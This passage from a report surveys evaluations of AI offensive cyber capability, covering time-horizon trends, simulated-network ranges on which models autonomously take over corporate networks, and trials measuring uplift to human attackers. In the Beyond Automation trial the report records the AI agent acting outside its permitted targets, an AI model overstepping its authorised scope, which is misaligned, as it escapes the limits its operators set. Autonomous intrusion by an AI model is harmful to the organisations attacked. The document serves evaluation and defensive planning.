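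Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were far above the trend line. If Sonnet 4.5 had been exactly on the 4.7-month trend, a model released six months later should have had an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes. But Mythos Preview had a 100% success rate on tasks of eight hours or more, under the same token limit. In May 2026, AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or part of a new, faster one.

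In July 2026, AISI reported that open-weight models lagged four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI could measure this lag by comparing models' results directly, without working out how long any task would take a human. If horizons double every 4.7 months, this lag means that open models' horizons are between about a third and a little over half as long as those of the leading closed models.

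### The Lyptus Research study

The other main series began as a one-person project by Peters. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), which Peters called a rough research note, applied METR's method to five hacking benchmarks with tasks from half a second to 25 hours long. The horizon was doubling about every five months, and the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes. Peters later listed the study's weaknesses: each model had only one attempt at each task, the human times relied heavily on AI assistance, and all of the longer tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles.

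The project grew into Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, according to Peters's grant page, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. In a recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, Lyptus offered security professionals paid work supplying "real-world time data" on tasks matched to their skills. Ten professionals took part in the new study, which covered 291 tasks.

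Its results appeared in spring 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. It was about 30 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about three hours for the best models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. These figures are for 50% success with a budget of two million tokens. According to a summary of Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 452*, the two newest models were above both fitted lines, so the recent doubling time may be even shorter than 5.7 months.

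The two studies' results, six minutes in mid-2025 and three hours in early 2026, do not belong on the same trend line. Together they would imply a thirtyfold rise in about eight months, or a doubling time of under two months, which neither study found. At the pace Lyptus measured, six minutes would have grown to about 16 in eight months. Most of the jump must come from the new tasks, human times and test conditions rather than from improvement in the models.

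### Why the doubling times differ

| Estimate | Models counted from | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | About 2020 | 50% | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Early 2023 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, spring 2026 | 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
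| Lyptus, spring 2026 | 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

The start date makes the largest difference to the doubling time. Lyptus's figures of 9.8 and 5.7 months come from the same study and differ only in which models they include. When both series start in 2024, the Lyptus and AISI figures are a month apart. AISI's own figure ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which single model AISI leaves out, so a one-month gap between two studies with different tasks is hardly a disagreement. AISI also calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's software data for models since late 2024.

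The choice of success rate probably has little effect on how fast the horizon grows. If the curve were equally steep for every model, the 80% horizon would always be the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and both would double at the same rate. AISI's matching November estimates are consistent with this, and METR also finds very similar trends at the two levels. But the success rate greatly affects the length of the horizon itself. The invented model in the example above has a horizon of three hours at 50% and 69 minutes at 80%, so a headline that gives only one of these numbers will leave a different impression depending on which it gives.

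The choice of human baseline also affects the horizon more than its pace of growth. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) used a live hacking competition held in March 2025, in which 3,994 human teams solved at least one challenge. It found that AI could solve challenges that took a median participant about an hour. Peters's estimate from a few months later, based on expert times, was six minutes. Median participants are slower than experts, so the same challenge counts as a longer task when measured by their times. The tasks and agents also differed, so the choice of baseline may explain only part of the tenfold gap.

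If everyone in a study took twice as long, every horizon would double and the trend line would move up without becoming steeper. The slope changes only when the percentage error grows or shrinks with task length. If experts estimated the length of five-minute tasks correctly but doubled the length of five-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between, a true doubling time of 5.5 months would appear to be 4.7. An error in the opposite direction would make progress look slower. AISI still relies on estimates for most of its tasks and has only a few timings for its longest ones, so an error of this size is quite possible. Lyptus's professional timings are an advantage here, although ten people can't have timed each of the 291 tasks many times.

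The two token budgets, 2 million and 2.5 million, are too similar to explain much of the gap between the studies, but larger budgets would have changed both studies' charts.

### What token limits do to the trend

The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised its budget from two million tokens to ten million. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at a pace of one doubling every 5.7 months. A secondary summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, says the 10.5-hour figure came from rerunning only the tasks that the model had failed. If so, part of the gain came from the second try rather than the extra tokens.

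A fixed budget limit can also make the trend look slower than it is. AISI found that newer models gain more from a bigger budget, so the limit understates their capability most and flattens the line. Kassianik and colleagues saw a related pattern on Cybench, where success rose with the budget, but far from uniformly.

Raising the limit only for new models would create the opposite problem, because the chart would then combine gains from better models with gains from higher spending. AISI keeps its limit at 2.5 million tokens partly so that results stay comparable over time. Rerunning the old models with the larger budget too would be fairer, but it costs money, and it would probably make the recent trend steeper. A chart that holds the attacker's spending in dollars constant might be more useful for planning defences, since a well-funded group has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens.

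### Running out of long tasks

A logistic curve can pin down a model's 80% horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%, only if the model fails some tasks. When a model solves almost everything, much longer horizons also fit the data. This is why AISI's estimates for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have such large upper error bars.

If AISI's six tasks of eight hours or more were a random sample of all hacking tasks of that length, a model that could solve only 80% of such tasks would still have about a one-in-four chance of solving all six (0.8⁶ is 0.26). Running each task ten times does not help much, because it measures the model's reliability on those six tasks and provides little evidence about other tasks. Mythos Preview's perfect record makes a long horizon likely, but it is not enough to tell whether that horizon is, say, 12 hours or 40.

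AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Any estimate beyond the longest task depends on the assumption that success keeps falling along the same curve. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect that. They reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible curve that let difficulty rise faster at some task lengths than at others. Between two and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. At other lengths, the relationship was close to METR's straight line. The flexible curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line on all 12 measures they used.

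A rise from three minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold and look identical on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons on METR's tasks grew exponentially. They studied METR's suite, which is mostly software work, and hacking tasks may not have the same flat stretch. If they do, a modest improvement could have carried the models after Sonnet 4.5 across it quickly on the cyber charts, because Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes is in the middle of that range. There could also be a flat or steep stretch beyond 12 hours, where nobody has enough tasks to check.

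### A faster trend or two unusual models

Estimates of a single model's horizon are imprecise. METR's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report* put that model's 50% horizon on software tasks at 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of the range is nearly five times the bottom, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the recent pace of METR's trend. One model somewhat above the trend line is therefore weak evidence of acceleration. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are better evidence because they came from different companies and both exceeded the trend by a wide margin, but AISI measured both on the same few long tasks.

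Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked the break with a broader set of data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared the new models with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached a score that the trend would have reached about seven months later, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of one to five months. Both intervals exclude zero, so measurement noise is unlikely to explain either lead. The index includes AISI's tests, so it is not a fully independent check, but ExploitBench, ExploitGym and an Anthropic benchmark also contributed much of Mythos Preview's lead.

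Some of the public argument over the size of the jump came from people confusing versions of the model. Epoch AI found an early version of Mythos Preview very close to GPT-5.5 and the April version much stronger. METR's chart includes only an early version. AISI calculates that adding it to METR's software data shortens the doubling time from 4.2 months to 4, which looks like no break in the trend. But AISI tested a newer version in its May update, so the small change in METR's trend is not strong evidence against the larger jump in the cyber data.

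If the jump is real, progress could continue at the old pace from a higher starting point, or the pace itself could have increased. Two models released within weeks of each other cannot show which happened, because the difference would appear only in later models. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on exploit tests in September 2026 suggest that progress did not stall after the spring, but those tests do not measure task length, and METR's chart ends with Mythos Preview in May, as Nguyen and Fithian note. Finding out would require several later models and a larger set of tasks long enough for those models to fail. For models since 2024, a doubling time of about five or six months is reasonably well supported, though token limits make this estimate more likely to understate the pace of progress than to overstate it.

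## Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model can attempt a whole intrusion without harming anyone. Ranges give testers longer and messier problems than the single-task suites, where the best models can now solve nearly every task. Models have improved quickly on ranges. No model had completed AISI's 32-step corporate range before April 2026. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much harder network in every run that finished, though neither network had a security team defending it.

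### What a range adds to single tasks

AISI at first adapted public capture-the-flag challenges. Ghanem (2025) wrote in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these were unrealistic and fairly simple, and represented defensive monitoring poorly, so the institute began building its own networks. These had a mix of operating systems, realistic layouts and some defensive tools.

In a single task, the model knows which program or website to attack, and its work ends when it has the flag. In a range, the model is given a goal, such as taking over the network, and must work out how to reach it. It has to plan which machine to try first, use what it learned on one machine to get into the next, and recover when something fails. Irregular had found models weak at these skills in late 2025.

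A model's chance of completing a long attack depends heavily on how well it links steps and recovers from failures. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting through each step of a 32-step attack, and a single failure ends the attempt. Its chance of finishing is 0.95³², or about 19%. At 99% per step, the chance of finishing is about 72%. If the 95% model notices each failure and gets one independent second try, its chance rises to 99.75% per step and about 92% for the whole attack, although it is no better at any single hacking skill. Real steps vary in difficulty and are not independent, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a moderate improvement can take a model from completing almost no attacks to completing most of them.

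Testers count the steps a model completes in a run and record whether it reaches the final goal. Step counts capture gradual progress that full completions miss, but they are easy to misread because the steps are not equally hard, and an attacker who completes 16 of 32 steps may have nothing worth stealing yet. AISI therefore also marks milestones along the chain, the last of which is full takeover of the network.

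AISI usually plots the average number of steps completed against the number of tokens used, with one line for each model. As The Decoder describes it, the line for GPT-4o flattens early, while the lines for the newest models climb steeply past one million tokens. A flat line suggests that the model is stuck but doesn't show why. AISI points out that the model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or may have the skill but be unable to keep a long plan going.

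### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Most of the published results come from a range called The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines divided into four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it could break in from outside. AISI allows each run up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit it uses for its time horizons. At July 2026 list prices, a run of that length cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

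In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps over the ten attempts. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. The three successful runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs must have averaged about 18. Much of its lead over Opus 4.6 therefore came from the three successful runs.

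GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives its first published result as two completions in ten attempts, and AISI's May update reported three in ten. By then AISI had also received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. AISI noted that a developer can improve a model's capability notably this way without releasing a new model. A chart that gives each model name a single point can't show such an improvement.

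Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs physical machinery. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack. The April version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the failure was little evidence about its ability to hack industrial systems. The newer checkpoint completed the range in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. Models completed The Last Ones earlier, even though it has more than four times as many steps, so the number of steps in a range is a poor guide to its difficulty.

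Neither range had active defenders or any penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say in April whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models.

### What ten attempts can show

Range runs are long and fairly expensive, so testers usually make about ten per model. With so few, the observed success rate can be far from the true one, meaning the rate the model would show over a very large number of runs. A Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of true rates that fit the result. For x successes in n attempts, the 95% interval is approximately:

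centre = (x + 1.92) / (n + 3.84)

half-width = 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96) / (n + 3.84)

For three successes in ten, the centre is 4.92 divided by 13.84, or about 36%, and the half-width is about 25 percentage points, so the interval runs from 11% to 60%. If testers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The formula pulls the centre towards 50%, as if the testers had seen roughly two extra successes and two extra failures. As a result, a perfect record in a few attempts does not count as proof of perfect reliability.

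| Range | Model | Attacks completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

The intervals for the two Mythos Preview checkpoints overlap considerably. If the checkpoints were equally capable and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, the newer one would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time. The results on The Last Ones alone are therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. Cooling Tower strengthens the evidence, since the newer checkpoint completed that range after the older one had failed to complete it.

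Failed attempts should be interpreted with the same caution. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 28%. So when no model has completed a range, models may be unable to do it, or they may be able to do it one time in five but nobody has run enough attempts to see it. The difference is important if an attacker can try against many companies.

The intervals cover only chance variation between runs on the same network. Extra runs provide little evidence about how a model would do on other networks, just as extra runs on AISI's six longest single tasks provide little evidence about other tasks. AISI left its ranges out of its time-horizon estimates because it had only two in May 2026.

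### Zero Energy

AISI spent the following months building harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its design. The work took five months.

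The builders of the earlier ranges had left a weak route for the model to find, but on Zero Energy they deliberately left none. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, says the aim was to test whether a model could discover and exploit a route for itself in a network that experts had tried to make secure. The builders had worked through the ways an attacker might get in (threat modelling) and put the design through a security review. The model still knew that its job was to attack the network.

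AISI published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier, did so on all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team responded to the attacks, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended.

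The Wilson interval for 12 successes in 12 runs starts at about 76%, and the interval for 11 in 11 starts at about 74%. Leaving out GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run is reasonable because an infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut it short. Counting that run as a failure would lower the bottom of the model's interval to about 65%. Even at the lowest of these figures, the two Astra models can break into this particular network most of the time.

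Both models succeeded every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. Constantin reports that its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Most headlines used the fastest run, in which GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes at an estimated cost of $50. That is about a third of its median time and less than a third of its median cost. A company estimating how long it would have to detect such an intruder should start from the median and treat five hours as the bad case.

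Some news coverage also compared the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that building a test and passing it are different tasks. A useful comparison would need skilled human attackers working on the same network.

OpenAI's best result went from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol in July to a perfect record with its September models. Part of this jump may come from the scoring, because a moderate gain in reliability at each of 32 steps can turn almost certain failure into almost certain success. AISI also says that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. But the Astra models also seem to have worked in a way that AISI had not seen in its ranges before. According to Thesis9, AISI saw both of them do "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses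 about the network, testing them, and building their own tools when the existing ones were not enough.

Some limits on the result are more serious than others. The safeguards were deliberately switched off, and the public product is more restricted. OpenAI said it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber help and extra vetting for users who want broader access.

The models had no login details, but they could accidentally reach internal systems that should have been closed to them. AISI says they in effect started from assumed compromise, as if an intruder already had a foothold in the network. Zero Energy therefore mostly tested whether the models could move through a network and take it over, not whether they could break in. Criminals can get a foothold with a stolen password, so starting with a foothold is quite realistic, but these runs don't show how often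 the models would have got in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

The biggest gap in these tests is the lack of human defenders. The models got past Zero Energy's automated security controls, but on a well-run corporate network, staff also investigate alerts, disconnect suspicious machines and cancel stolen passwords. An intrusion that takes 15 hours gives them a lot of time to do this. Staff might catch the Astra models in the first hour, or the models might notice the response and adapt, but these runs provide no evidence either way.

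The network was also smaller than most corporate ones, with no cloud systems and no real users. Thesis9 observes that a smaller network has fewer weak points to find but takes less work to explore. Zero Energy is also only one network, and a second built to the same standard might have had no usable route at all.

AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for technical capability, because a model that always succeeds has not reached its limit. But the success rate against a live, defended company could be much lower, because the simulated network had no defenders. Even with this limitation, the Zero Energy results are the strongest public evidence so far that models can plan and carry out a complete attack by themselves. AISI judged that they supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models, and the NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.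 AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

### Detection and fully hardened targets

Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra cover some of what Zero Energy left out. The company worked with OpenAI and used three sets of tests, ranging from short exercises to long operations. On the 22 short exercises, called Atomic Challenges, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in two areas: simulated network attacks, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 94%, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from Sol's 85%.

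The third area was evasion, which means avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%, although Astra was much better than Sol elsewhere. Astra solved 20 of the 22 exercises at least once, and because it never failed in the other two areas, the two it never solved must have been evasion exercises. There were few exercises, and evasion may be hard to improve with the training OpenAI used. Still, the result suggests that the lack of defenders in Zero Energy could have made a real difference, because a model that gets caught half the time at one stage of an attack has a poor chance of staying hidden through many stages.

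CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long, multi-stage operations, is closer to a range. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from Sol's 27%, and that it succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. This is a big improvement, but much smaller than the jump from zero to 100% on Zero Energy. The ten scenarios vary in difficulty, so the average rises gradually as models become able to complete more of them, whereas a single range can only show whether a model has passed that range's level. The gradual rise is probably the better guide to how capability is growing.

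In FrontierCyber, the third set, models must break current off-the-shelf software and hardware that has no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, or 38%, and Sol solved 34, or 15%.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, but its predictions were not very accurate. GPT-6 Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. A claim such as "the model can now do Hard challenges" can therefore mislead. The zeros at the Elite level look more meaningful, although they too depend on which products Irregular chose.

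In one case study, GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages, and used it to run its own code. Irregular had turned off the browser's protective sandbox for the test, and a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. In another case study, the model found a flaw in a widely used open-source database that let it run commands with the database's permissions. The flaw was still present in the latest release.

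Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. GPT-6 Astra failed against the company's fully hardened targets, but it did better on Zero Energy, which AISI also counts as hardened, and it took full control of a hardened operating system in OpenAI's own test. The wide range of defences described as "hardened" may explain the difference. Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, so it was much better protected than a neglected office network, but that is a different standard from a product whose maker has spent years closing off whole classes of attack. GPT-6 Astra may be able to beat ordinary good security and some very strong products but still fail against the most heavily protected ones.

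Irregular sells testing to AI developers, and it assessed this model together with the company that made it. The American consultancy Booz Allen publishes its own measure, the Cyber Weapon Index, but it also sells cyber services and could gain customers if companies become more alarmed about AI attacks. Both companies' measurements may still be right, but their commercial interests are a reason to give more weight to results that a government institute or a competitor has also found, as AISI has for GPT-6 Astra's skill at long operations.

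### How far open-weight models trail

All the leading range results so far came from closed models. The lag between them and open-weight models is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before the same capability is available without monitoring or access limits.

AISI's July 2026 estimate of four to seven months takes its lower figure from GLM-5.2's results on the narrow tasks and its upper figure from the ranges. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and was never the strongest closed model at hacking.

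This pattern would make sense if open models had caught up faster on individual skills than on sustained operations, but AISI treats the range comparison as the weaker evidence because it has few ranges and many narrow tasks. Open models are also cheaper to run. A full 100-million-token run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker with $85 could pay for one run with Opus or about 70 with DeepSeek. Extra attempts help little, however, if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

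In October, Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months, near the top of AISI's range. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) followed on 8 December. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was the strongest closed model at the time, though Anthropic has since released better ones. By these dates, Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four months after Claude Mythos 5, and its weights about five months after. AISI says the gap has "broadly held".

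AISI compared the two models on three new ranges with better security than The Last Ones. One of them, Doing Life, is a small corporate network with baseline protections. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these include real-time antivirus software on every machine, and that AISI had disabled weaker login methods. Both models used the same agent with no internet connection. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot released it.

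Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the Doing Life attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi K3.1 Pro also completed a harder version, Doing Life Advanced, once. Neither model completed Zero Energy. The 95% intervals for the Doing Life success rates are 11% to 60% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6% to 51% for Mythos 5. It is therefore fair to call the models "comparable", but these counts alone would also fit one model being twice as reliable as the other. The finding that an openly available model can sometimes complete such an attack is much firmer, because a single success is enough to establish it.

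Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that each successful attack cost only about $42, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, so the testers did not need to modify it or trick it into helping.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had tried to limit the danger in another way, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the weights. This lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so general progress added far more hacking ability than the filtering removed. Kimi K3 had also scored well below the leading models on The Last Ones in July.

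If the gap stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra, and so regularly complete Zero Energy, between January and April 2027. This estimate extrapolates from a few models, and AISI cautioned in July that its own estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the big jumps closed models had made that spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched a closed model released after those jumps, which makes the early dates more plausible than they were in July. An open-weight model would still have to go from failing Zero Energy to solving it, which took OpenAI's models from July to September.

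## Experiments with human users and records of real attacks

Few public experiments have measured how much AI helps human attackers. Trials of chatbots from 2024 and 2025 found little measurable help, while a 2026 trial of an agent found a lot. In 2026, real attackers began using AI agents more often, mainly to exploit familiar weaknesses faster.

### How an uplift experiment works

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model, give everyone the same tasks and time limit, and compare how many people in each group succeed and how long they take. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be better or worse at hacking than people who don't.

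Uplift in success is usually the difference between the success rates with and without AI. If 40% of people succeed without AI and 58% succeed with it, the uplift is 18 percentage points. The ratio can matter more when success is rare. A rise from 2% to 6% is four points, but it triples the number of successful attackers.

Small trials can easily miss a real effect. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one trial to the next, is:

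√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With 39 people in each group and rates of 40% and 58%, the standard error is about 11 points, and the 95% interval for the uplift runs from about −4 to 40 points. The result is not statistically significant, but it is consistent with both no benefit and a very large one. Researchers would need about 117 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of this size.

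Some larger comparisons lack random assignment. In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box held a 72-hour contest called NeuroGrid. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* counts 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-agent teams that attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* says the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high, but only 1.7 times as high among teams that solved at least one challenge. These figures imply that AI teams were nearly twice as likely to solve at least one challenge. That could be because AI helped beginners get started, or because casual players mostly entered the human-only category. The results don't show which explanation is right, and Hack The Box addressed its report to security executives who might buy its training.

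### Trials with chatbots

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial that Meta ran with 62 of its employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and the others had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each person spent an hour on a hacking challenge without AI, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Meta's own Llama 3 405B as a chatbot. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed.

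Novices completed 22% more phases with the model and took about nine minutes less per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge even with AI.

Everyone worked without the model in the first hour and with it in the second, so any benefit from AI is mixed up with the benefit of practice. The researchers could have separated the two by having half the participants start with AI. A benefit may also have been hidden because some participants had meetings to get to, and some were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers because observers wanted the complete output. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their trial could detect only large effects. The trial is fair evidence that this model did not turn novices into capable attackers, but it does not rule out smaller gains.

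AISI commissioned a larger and better-designed trial from RAND, an American research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the trial, in which a randomly chosen half of the 157 participants had access to AI tools. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and used leading models of the previous year, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three attack chains involving networks, operating systems and software vulnerabilities.

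On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among more technical participants. The estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant. If RAND had divided its participants evenly into two skill levels, each with an AI group and a control group, each group would have had about 39 people, as in the calculation above. With groups that small, a real 18-point benefit could fail to reach statistical significance.

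Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. When both groups score close to zero, a trial shows that the help was not enough to finish the task, but it may not detect whether the help got people further than they would have gone alone. AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, more than it helped with every later step.

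Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These estimates were also not statistically significant, and they compare only the people who finished. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, but slowly, their times would raise the AI group's average, and the comparison would understate how much time AI saved a typical finisher.

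Refusals also reduced the measured uplift. Half of the people with AI access had at least one query refused, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore partly measured the models' safeguards, which an attacker with an unrestricted model would not face.

### Trials with agents

By the time RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026, newer AI agents could already solve its challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues reran them with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using its Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the total cost was less than $20. The researchers' instructions required no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process stalled. People using chatbots a few months earlier had eight hours and almost never solved the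 harder challenges.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out such attacks. This is plausible, but the researchers ran the agent themselves and did not watch novices try, so the rerun is strong evidence of what the agent can do but weaker evidence of what novices would do with it. They also saw one model build on progress that a different model had made on the same target, so not every solution began from scratch.

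In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent to half of 40 participants doing penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. The researchers paired participants mainly by experience, then randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model. Each participant had eight hours to attack a separate copy of the same simulated network. Experts checked the reported weaknesses and scored them from one point for minor information to eight for complete control of a machine. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

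| Result | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66.0 | 26.8 | 76 |
| Average number of confirmed findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found a weakness inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, a split this lopsided in either direction would occur only about four times in 10,000. AI raised the rate of reaching the internal network by 50 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of 24 to 76 points. The benefit is very likely real for this network and model, but its size is uncertain. The AI cost around $7.50 per participant, about 5% of the roughly $150 each was paid.

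Expertise still mattered a lot. The highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI, while the best AI-assisted score was 135. People without AI also found 16 weaknesses that nobody in the AI group found, including a critical one. The AI group made more false or duplicate claims, and the experts rejected about 26% of its findings, compared with about 19% of the other group's.

Yu and colleagues suggest that people and AI together got further than either could alone. The comparison with people alone supports this, but the comparison with the agent alone is much weaker evidence because the agent had only one run. Even if the agent alone had the same 65% chance of reaching the internal network as the people using it, a single run would fail 35% of the time. The activity logs contain some evidence that people helped. One participant moved the agent to a new target when it stalled and then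 got into the internal network, whereas the agent on its own kept working on the first target. Another told the agent to keep looking after it had reported that no options remained, and the agent later found a way in.

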